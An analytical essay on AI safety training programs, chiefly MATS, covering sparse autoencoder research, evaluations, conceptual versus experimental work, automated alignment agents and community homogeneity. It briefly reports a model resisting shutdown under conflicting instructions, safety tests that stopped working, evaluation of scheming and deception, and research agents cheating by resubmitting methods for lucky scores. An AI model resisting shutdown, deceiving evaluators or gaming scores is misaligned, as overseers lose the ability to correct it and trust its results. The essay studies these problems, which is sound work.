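MATS put fairly little labor directly into sparse autoencoders. Twenty-eight fellows over ten weeks comes to a little over five person-years. If they continued into the four-month extension at the same rate as the rest of the cohort, the total was about ten. The roughly 120 interpretability staff in the 2025 count of the field do that much work in a month. Most of the money and effort spent on sparse autoencoders must therefore have come from established researchers.

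Betting on sparse autoencoders looks reasonable given what people knew in late 2023. The method had produced some striking early results and would have helped with many other problems if it had worked as hoped. But researchers waited too long to test it. They could have compared the first autoencoders with linear probes, which already existed, instead of spending more than a year improving reconstruction scores. Each paper that beat the previous score looked like progress, and newcomers had little reason to question a measure that their supervisors used.

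The field corrected itself, and much of the correction came from people who had promoted the method. Nanda, who had trained perhaps more newcomers in mechanistic interpretability than anyone else, helped write both 2025 studies. He deserves credit for this, because many scientists find it hard to publish evidence against their own agenda. But an agenda that depends so much on a few leading researchers can shrink as quickly as it grew. If those researchers have now become too pessimistic, there may be few senior people left to supervise a newcomer who wants to show they are wrong.

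### Whether trained people moved on easily

DeepMind claims that the skills of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems, citing their experience of working with a model's internals, investigating odd behaviour in depth, and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. The team has an interest in believing this, but some of its projects support the claim. In one, it traced a model's resistance to being shut down to conflicting instructions, mostly by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt. The model had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

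Fellows have made the change too, in two projects that did not depend on sparse autoencoders. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised at MATS, worked on stopping a model from learning an unwanted pattern when every training example contains it. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the models they were trained from. They found that much of the difference was in when the models reconsidered an answer, since the original models could already reconsider if prompted at the right moment.

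One researcher who had worked on DeepMind's early probing experiments said in the exchange with Marks that he had since moved mainly to evaluations and other work on model internals. He is only one example, and he already had a job with a large team. Nanda's impression in 2024 was that fellows often, though not always, wanted to stay in the area they had worked on at MATS.

The change was probably harder for someone who had spent a year improving autoencoder designs and was looking for a first job. Most of their programming and experimental skills would still be useful, but their papers would be on a topic that employers were losing interest in. This could matter a great deal, since more than 60 percent of the winter 2023-24 fellows named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program. MATS could check by comparing the later careers of its interpretability fellows with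 those of other fellows from the same cohorts.

### Whether evaluations became the next crowd

MATS planned to expand evaluations when it cut interpretability, but evaluations didn't grow much at first. In the winter of 2023-24, 18 percent of fellows worked on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and 17 percent on oversight or control. A year later, the shares were 22 and 31 percent respectively. If any agenda replaced interpretability, it was oversight and control, though its share was still smaller than the 44 percent interpretability had held.

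Later trends are harder to identify because MATS now puts most experimental work into a single Empirical track. In the autumn 2026 program, the cybersecurity stream built benchmarks, and the scheming stream measured, among other things, how often models pursue their overseers' approval instead of what their developers want. Other streams included forecasting, pandemic modelling and protective equipment against engineered diseases, so evaluations did not dominate the program.

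Evaluations share some of the features that made sparse autoencoders attractive to newcomers. A fellow can often test a model through the interface customers use and get a number that is easy to report and compare. The risk is also similar, because a field could spend years improving such scores, just as interpretability researchers improved reconstruction scores, without the scores measuring what matters. DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they should lie, and then fail against a model that deceives more carefully.

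The main argument for training more evaluators is that someone other than the AI companies should check their models. A commenter on the 2024 retrospective, who worked in AI policy, noted that the three organisations fellows most wanted to meet at a careers fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He suspected that most fellows could do more good by working at government institutes or METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, or by starting something new. He also thought the leading companies could attract good technical staff without much help.

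Nanda replied that both companies and governments need good evaluators, and that the institutes and METR were solid choices for people who wanted to do evaluations. But those organisations did little besides evaluations, and only 18 percent of the cohort had worked on them, so he was not surprised that interpretability fellows preferred companies with strong interpretability teams. MATS added that some people in the field look down on work that only buys time, because it leaves the problem of making AI safe to someone else. MATS did not share this attitude, but the attitude may have kept some newcomers away from evaluations.

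MATS also asked how many people the government institutes, METR and Apollo Research were hiring, and whether they wanted technical researchers or policy staff. The answer matters more than general views on the value of evaluations. If many jobs are unfilled, another 20 fellows a year could do a lot of good, but if few are, most of them would have to find other work or compete with people who were already qualified.

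Evaluations can also reflect the assumptions of the people who design them. Transformer cites a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years earlier, when scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk, but raises the concern that a small group of researchers who already expect AI systems to turn against people will interpret ambiguous behaviour as evidence of scheming. Adding more evaluators would help little if they all came from the same group.

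The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case may be the strongest reason not to train evaluators at the expense of other researchers. The model's safety tests stopped giving reliable results, and it took interpretability researchers to find out why and partly repair them. A program that had replaced all its interpretability streams with evaluation streams would have trained nobody for that job.

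## Whether programs favour tractable experiments over conceptual work

Interpretability and evaluations are separate agendas, but both let newcomers run experiments and get results within weeks. Some critics think this explains their popularity better than scientific merit does. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, a theorist who has mentored at MATS, uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

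Wentworth assumes that the field has gone wrong and tries to explain why. He links to earlier essays instead of arguing the point, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would, he writes, take hundreds of pages. He also admits that, if his main explanation is right, the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

### Selection and flinching

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or something like it. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge questions too hard to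 answer alone. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Nobody in the story behaves unreasonably. But funders can see that Bob has results more easily than they can tell whether the results matter, so over time most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

His other explanation is that researchers turn away from problems they don't know how to start. Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that a system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, and wonders whether they could manage without trusting the sensors at all. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she has "flinched away" to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that the easier work is useful at the margin, or that near-term AI will solve the hard part. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't need a reason, because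 the people around her act as if her work is useful.

The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants planned how to solve a puzzle game in one attempt, and those who got stuck apparently kept inventing assumptions that made the puzzle simpler. One reader doubted that alignment researchers do this, since their community rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another thought a much more common failure was never asking what it would take to make superintelligent AI safe.

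The two explanations call for different remedies. If selection is the problem, a program could keep Alice by paying her for longer and judging her on what she has learned. That would not help Carol, who would spend the extra time on her easier problem. For her case, Wentworth recommends recruiting people who can see how to start on the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He blames effective altruism student clubs for bringing in fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He has tried training people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. A later reviewer of the post objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, but gave no figures.

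### A ten-week deadline

MATS fellows usually have ten to twelve weeks before they present their work, and a review of that work partly determines whether they get an extension. Alice does badly under these conditions because her best possible result is a clear account of why an approach fails, which is harder to present than a graph.

The size of this effect depends on how many people the program drops. Suppose that 13 percent of a cohort work on conceptual problems, which was the agency track's share in Winter 2024-25, and that half of them continue into the extension, compared with 79 percent of everyone else. The overall continuation rate is then about 75 percent, as at MATS, and the conceptual share among those who continue falls from 13 to 9 percent. If the first job after the program filters people at the same rates, the share falls below 6 percent. The continuation rates for the two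 groups are invented, and MATS doesn't seem to have published rates by track. But they show that a small group's share can fall by more than half in two steps even when about three quarters of people continue at each step.

The idea of flinching fits mentored programs less well, because in many streams the mentor sets the direction and the fellow never faces Carol's choice. Any flinching would come from applicants choosing among streams or mentors looking for projects that a newcomer can finish. A mentor who has made progress on a hard problem can also show a fellow where to start, which a newcomer would otherwise have to find alone.

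Commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one MATS mentor wrote that, with a deadline, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can easily assess, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. A large majority of the projects at the most recent poster session he had seen looked to him like fairly shallow investigations, though he had only skimmed them and conceded that deep work is hard to complete in three months. He spent his own three-month internship in 2017 thinking about AI safety and writing some blog posts, and he believed this led him to think more deeply afterwards. For his latest stream he therefore chose people who seemed happy to "sit around and think" without feeling they had to produce anything, but he didn't yet know how it would turn out.

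Ryan Kidd, who wrote the essay and helps run MATS, responded to a related worry about competition for extensions. He noted that MATS had accepted most of the previous cohort into the extension, so the pressure might not be very strong. That is a fair point about the extension, but fellows also have to impress employers, who are much more selective.

### Replies to Wentworth

Replying under Wentworth's post, Leo Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on its core. He compared the post's argument to an old complaint by researchers in language processing and computer vision, who insisted that language had some true essence and that neural networks trained on text were only matching surface patterns. These researchers could point to real weaknesses, and they were right that making networks bigger would not be enough on its own, but they were wrong to conclude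 that the networks represented no progress towards intelligence. Gao added that at least 90 percent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference do nothing to advance general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the most popular work is poor too, so newcomers copy the wrong examples. He proposed testing whether a piece of work would still be relevant after the rest of the alignment problem had been solved, with all the changes this would bring. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI as well, since many academics disliked OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how performance improves with scale.

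Gao's analogy shows that a field can succeed without addressing what its critics consider essential. It is weaker evidence that alignment research is succeeding, because AI developers could measure whether each new model did more than the last. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment researchers have no such measure. They can't safely let a powerful system have the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and have to judge how much these reveal. A mistaken approach to alignment could therefore look productive for much longer than a mistaken approach to building AI.

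The exchange also narrowed the disagreement. Wentworth agreed that interpretability was culturally quite different from the work he was criticising, and said it would plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the field seems to have. He dismissed four other lines of work that Gao defended, including scalable oversight and model organisms, as practically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Exempting interpretability fits poorly with his argument, because the clearest recorded case of a group being misled by an easy measure comes from that field. Researchers there spent a long time improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores, though the most damaging results came out after he wrote.

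Some theorists disliked the post too. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, as a gathering of people making progress on the right problems. One of its organisers replied that blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly and uninformed. He thought work on debate was vitally important, and that alarming demonstrations of AI misbehaviour probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays. He considered theory neglected and possibly crucial, but thought it might also arrive too late or fail, in which case mainstream methods would matter most. He also worried that contempt for other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory. He passed on a colleague's argument that making an idea work in a real experiment is one of the main ways to find out whether you have fooled yourself.

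Another theorist in the same discussion agreed that mainstream work was valuable but thought the relevant question was where one more researcher would do the most good. Theoretical work has far fewer people, so an extra person there should count for more. This argument for dividing a field's labour doesn't require anyone to believe that the mainstream is worthless, but it does require some confidence that the theoretical agendas have a reasonable chance of success.

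A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* defended choosing problems partly by tractability. The reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and that most of the post expresses his taste for approaches that resemble physics. Another reviewer found the post's account of flinching insightful but didn't think researchers always had to confront the central problem directly, because people with well-developed taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

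Defenders of experimental training also claim that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. One commenter argued this in a discussion of MATS's recruitment, and added that alignment experiments have become technically harder as AI models have grown more complex. If so, the field needs skilled experimenters more than new concepts. Others replied that senior researchers had long had more ideas than time, and that one had published a list of projects more than three years earlier. They also argued that a long list of ideas may consist of variations on the same few beliefs, and that the field still lacks any idea likely to solve alignment outright.

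Both sides may be right, because they mean different things by a good idea. A senior researcher with twenty experiments they haven't run can use a fellow, but that is little evidence that those are the experiments the field most needs.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Employers' preferences also shape what programs teach. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, and sorted the people the field needs into three types.

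Connectors start research agendas by linking theory to experiment and choosing what to test based on their own understanding of the problem. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Iterators develop agendas by running many experiments quickly and learning from each. MATS named Ethan Perez of Anthropic as the central example and also included Neel Nanda. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful but contribute most by communicating and by managing people and projects. MATS acknowledged that few people fit one type perfectly and that the differences tend to blur with experience.

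| Who was asked | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a large backlog of experiments. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's vision and don't want a second Connector. Funders preferred proposals on a few established directions, including MATS mentors' agendas, over many speculative new ones. Many interviewees wanted roughly fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

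One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem with the survey, because an organisation that doesn't exist yet can't answer questions about hiring, and the person who might start it is the kind of Connector that existing organisations don't need. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations.

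MATS decided to favour Iterators in its admissions because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. Speed on a coding test is some evidence of a person's potential as an Iterator. Most interviewees thought experts could recognise a strong Connector only by talking with the person at length, usually over weeks. Connectors also take longer to become useful, since they need to absorb many competing views and have their own ideas criticised. MATS concluded that judging them on short-term results would do them a disservice, and that for them the program should be closer to a residency than a boot camp. MATS had recognised the difficulty Wentworth described later that year, but its admissions tests remained much better suited to finding Iterators than Connectors.

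By the end of 2025, employers' expectations had begun to change. In interviews MATS Research held then, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. MATS thought training people to set agendas might already be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones. It described its report on the interviews as a synthesis of impressions and hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. When a reader asked, a MATS representative said companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

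### Fewer theorists of agency

Kidd thinks that the share of MATS fellows with a strong Connector disposition has fallen over time, but that their number has generally risen because the cohorts have grown. He also credits MATS's attention to research diversity when it chooses mentors. He gave no figures, but the claim is arithmetically plausible. MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023-24 and 120 in the summer of 2026, so the Connectors' share could have fallen by almost half without their number dropping.

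This doesn't answer Wentworth's complaint, because most Connectors run experiments, and a program could gain Connectors while losing its conceptual streams. Kidd himself described an increasing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas.

An informal count on a forum suggests how far this had gone for research on the theory of agency. The commenter listed six mentors, including Wentworth, who worked on the principles of agency in an early cohort, and found two in the late 2025 program. The agency track had five mentors by then, but the commenter counted two of them as studying AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and another as working mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. The commenter wasn't sure which early cohort the six belonged to, and someone else might have classified the mentors differently. MATS had fewer mentors in total at the time of the early cohort, so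 the share would have fallen more steeply than the number.

If the count is roughly right, it weakens one piece of evidence in MATS's favour. In Winter 2024-25, the agency track's ten fellows were a larger share of MATS's technical fellows than the nearest categories were of the field's technical staff. But if only two in five of them worked on the theory of agency, as in the later track, that is about four fellows.

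A critic accused MATS of "kicking out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that the critic meant two people, and the critic confirmed this. Kidd said both did important research and had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, but one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He called the decision tough and said MATS had relied on feedback from earlier fellows and on its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field. MATS offered to help both mentors find staff.

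The critic admitted to knowing no details, and later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered. But they still thought deferring to a committee was a poor excuse, because it makes responsibility easy to avoid. Kidd accepted that the choice of committee inevitably introduces some bias. The program had so few theorists of agency that two decisions, each defensible, could remove a large part of an agenda. However, MATS still offered an agent foundations stream in 2026.

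### When AI runs the experiments

Wentworth's argument depends on the contested claim that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Automation raises a separate concern about programs that teach mostly experimental skills, since it could make those skills less scarce even if the experiments are worth running.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a task that resembles many fellowship projects. Chen was an Anthropic fellow. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in a small language model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and was scored on three to five public benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked in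 parallel on each failure and shared their results. The researchers barred methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures the researchers chose. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

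For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. They could learn from each attempt, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some attempts do well by luck. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers closed 20 percent on average. In the summary's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents were only 20 percent ahead.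 Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic sells the model that powered the agents, which is another reason to have the study repeated independently.

Human guidance made no measurable difference either. The 30 runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as the 30 that didn't. But the human ideas were methods for fixing a failure that somebody had already identified and measured. The experiment didn't test whether people are better at deciding which failures to measure, which is closer to what a Connector does.

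Chen and colleagues recognise this limit. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Bowkis and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They divide tasks into crisp ones, where success is easy to verify, and fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. They count steering a body of research as a fuzzy task that people supervise badly, because human judgement about it is often systematically wrong. In their sketch, people still set the direction early in automation, and later act more like a funding body that judges the results of its grants.

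The work at risk of being automated first is therefore much like the work that suits a ten-week fellowship. Bob's project has a clear measure of success, a short cycle of trial and error, and a result he can present. Alice's lacks all three, so an AI agent would struggle with it too.

Automation could narrow research further. For each failure, the agents tended to settle on one method that the literature already favoured. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95 percent used one family of training techniques. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training may make the same errors, so a hundred agreeing results would be weaker evidence than they appear. An agenda with few published papers would presumably attract few agents, just as an agenda with few mentors attracts few fellows.

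This tendency can change, though. When Chen and colleagues had another model reject proposals that weren't novel enough, the novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The experienced human researchers' ideas scored only 36 and 41, no higher than the agents' did by default. A language model did the scoring. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

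Easier experiments might help theorists too. Kidd expects that demand for strategic knowledge may rise again as AI replaces some of the work of Iterators, and that there could be a surge in Connectors once agents make theoretical ideas easier to test. A theorist who used to need an engineering assistant might soon need only the money to run agents. This would ease one disadvantage of conceptual work in a short program, because Alice could test a rough idea in days.

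Programs have to decide whom to train before they know whether employers' needs will change. Most of the organisations interviewed in late 2025 expected to value Connectors more within two years. They also expected demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes the longest extension will be looking for a job in early 2028, just after the two years are up. People who expect very powerful AI sooner may still prefer to train Iterators, who become useful faster.

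Dropping experiments from the curriculum would be a mistake, however, because people need experience to judge the work that AI produces. The organisations told MATS that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without question. Interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. Iterators have traditionally developed it by running many experiments and seeing which predictions failed. If agents do most of that work, fellows will need other practice, such as designing a benchmark and finding out how an agent could score well on it without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues' agents provided some realistic examples. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

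Even if a program taught this well, its success would be hard to see. Some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell which fellows could direct their own research and which did well only under close supervision.

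## Whether programs pass on one community's worldview

A program could balance experiments and theory well and still produce fellows who all expect the same future. Critics who say programs pass on one worldview usually mean four beliefs: that very powerful AI systems may arrive within years, that humans may lose control of them, that a fairly small group can reduce this risk through technical research, and that people should choose careers based on where their effort will do the most good.

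A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. An economist may expect such systems by 2030 and think they will be harmless, and a civil servant may fear losing control of AI but trust in regulation. Critics charge that fellows receive the beliefs as a package.

This worldview comes from communities that overlap heavily. Rationalists, who try to improve their reasoning and gather on the forum LessWrong, were early to worry about misaligned AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings on AI risk, or his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Effective altruism contributed the rule for choosing careers and much of the money. Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally, gave its followers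 a reason to rank human extinction above almost any other problem. Fear of misaligned AI is older than these movements. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

### A study of the community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, asked how these communities develop and sustain themselves. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities:

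- building a community online, through forums and career advising;
- forecasting the progress of AI;
- writing research papers on AI safety;
- running competitions that award prizes.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the community's forums and career advice supply researchers, whose work in turn gives the community something to discuss and teach. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how others think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues count career development programs, along with forums and policy advocacy, among the ways the community spreads its ideas.

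They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on the risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She realises only later how much the community that guided her decisions also influences industry, the media and policymakers. The student has adopted the beliefs and chosen her career before she meets any mentor. If most newcomers resemble her, fellowships mostly receive people the community has already persuaded.

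Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, so their study can't show how much each of its practices changes anyone's beliefs. It also mostly leaves out parallel communities, including AI ethics researchers. Many specialised fields have career advice, prizes and jargon, so without a comparison it's hard to tell whether safety researchers are unusually uniform. The study came out in April 2024, when MATS cohorts were about half their current size.

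The lead researcher, Shazeda Ahmed, is a critic of the movement. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she calls its ideas "pretty niche" and says that the pursuit of human-level AI receives far more funding than work on everyday harms. She also worries that philanthropists who place journalists in major newsrooms may be spreading the community's ideology. Her views don't invalidate the study, but they are a reason for people with other sympathies to study the same question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study as evidence of a risk of intellectual monoculture and links that risk to the community's reliance on trust and reputation.

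The journal *First Monday* published the study in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, mainstream computer science isn't a neutral standard for judging how narrow AI safety is.

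The study's abstract and introduction drew three comments when someone posted them on LessWrong. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify its main point, another suggested formatting changes, and the poster explained that they hadn't written it. None of the comments disputed or accepted the argument. This criticism got little attention there, but three comments are too few to show that the community ignores outside criticism.

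### Why the community keeps to itself

Many alignment researchers publish first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. LessWrong is easier to join, but its moderators review each newcomer's first contribution, and some users' votes count for more than others'. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 56.5 percent of LessWrong's members work in computing and 63.9 percent favour consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right.

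David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

The belief that powerful AI is near makes this worse. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI in two years can reasonably decide not to wait for peer review. But outside reviewers are among the people most likely to question that timeline, so skipping their review also removes one of the checks on the belief. The podcast description of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* makes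 a similar point more harshly, describing the community as propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency."

Outsiders are partly to blame for the separation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their attitude to people's suspicion of religious recruiters. Peer review in machine learning also works badly, since overworked reviewers increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. Researchers who skip it may therefore lose less than they would in another science.

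### Hearing of a program and getting in

Fellows could arrive with the community's beliefs because of who hears about a program and whom it admits, or they could acquire those beliefs from what they read and discuss and from the people they live and work with.

The clearest evidence is about who hears of a program. In 2023, MATS wrote that it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with ties to effective altruism. MATS also received 381 responses to a form asking how people had heard of the program, and concluded that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

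MATS looked for applicants who already wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe because critics had accused training programs of producing people who would go on to make AI more powerful. For its summer 2023 cohort, it also advertised on Twitter and on the video channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a wide audience. It expected this advertising to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but few applicants had come through these channels when MATS wrote about them. These facts may no longer describe the program well. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. It is unlikely that so many applicants came only from a few forums.

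Career advisers can bring people into the community before any program does. The new edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide (2026) has a large updated section on AI. In *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a member of the effective altruism movement worries that advisers hurry newcomers into a few approved causes, including AI safety, when most should keep their existing career plans for now. *Now What?* describes a common argument among recruiters that someone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If recruiters take this literally and look for people who think as they do, they will enlarge the field without making its beliefs more varied.

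Admission criteria filtered people further. In 2023, MATS required applicants to have the background knowledge of someone who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Its ideal applicant was also strongly motivated to work on alignment, particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk. Someone who had read the arguments and found them weak could have met the knowledge requirement but would have had trouble showing that motivation. MATS no longer requires experience in AI safety, which should make it easier for people from outside the community to get in.

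Applicants also benefit from knowing the people who select them, an advantage that doesn't appear in formal requirements. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This is a sensible way for one small team to save time, but if dozens of teams do the same, a biologist without social ties to the field is at a disadvantage with all of them.

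### Reading, discussing and living together

MATS knew that fellows might simply adopt their mentors' opinions. In 2023 it invited seminar speakers with opposing views on alignment and told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without taking their conclusions on trust. One month into the program, each fellow submitted a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how the work would reduce it. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

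These measures encourage argument within limits. Fellows who write down a danger have to think about why their project matters, but they start from the assumption that there is a danger for it to address. Speakers with opposing views on alignment may disagree about interpretability or the value of theory while all agreeing that misaligned AI is the main problem. MATS's post doesn't say whether any speaker rejected that premise.

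MATS said that its fellows see far more of one another than of their mentors, and it considered this a safeguard. People in the same stream usually shared an office, so the program mixed the streams in its housing and discussion groups. A fellow working on interpretability would then have breakfast with someone who worked on governance and might think interpretability was a waste of time. This mixing should help keep research agendas from narrowing, but it does less to counter shared beliefs about the future if the housemates all came from the same forums.

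The wider social scene may matter more than one summer in shared housing. Transformer describes a Bay Area in which nearly every AI safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. Some people in rationalist and effective altruist circles only live with, date and talk online to one another. They could lose friends as well as a job if they changed their minds about AI. Nobody appears to have measured how many former fellows join this scene or whether it affects what they believe. A small field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade was bound to become close, and this also has benefits, since people who trust one another share unfinished work more readily.

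### Funders with shared ties

Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the training and also support many of the organisations that hire from the programs. Government research agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so these nonprofits seek funding from people who already worry about transformative AI. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on the transition to such AI. ARENA, which also trains alignment researchers, relies on the same group of donors as MATS.

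People also move between these organizations. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Transformer's sources said that people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and colleagues argue that many of the fund's grants strengthened these communities and increased their influence on outsiders. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt, but the communities carried on, which suggests that they do not depend on any single donor.

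People who fear AI unsurprisingly pay for research on its dangers. More worryingly, few of these donors have a reason to pay for work that might show the danger is smaller than they think. A skeptical researcher can look for a university post, but a fellowship for skeptics would need a funder, and neither governments nor these donors are likely to fund one.

Companies put pressure on researchers in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's future benefits faced a much lower bar inside the company than claims about its downsides. A fellow who goes from a program to a company may therefore find that alarming results are less welcome there than they were in the program.

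### What researchers disagree about

Researchers who share donors and forums still disagree about a great deal. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive, how it might go wrong, and what the field should do. Human-level AI here meant a system that can do roughly all economically valuable intellectual tasks more cheaply than a person. He reported how many people raised each view, but he didn't ask everyone about every topic, so the numbers in each row add up to less than 17.

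| Topic | One view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be a developed form of today's language models | 7 roughly agreed | 4 leaned against |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
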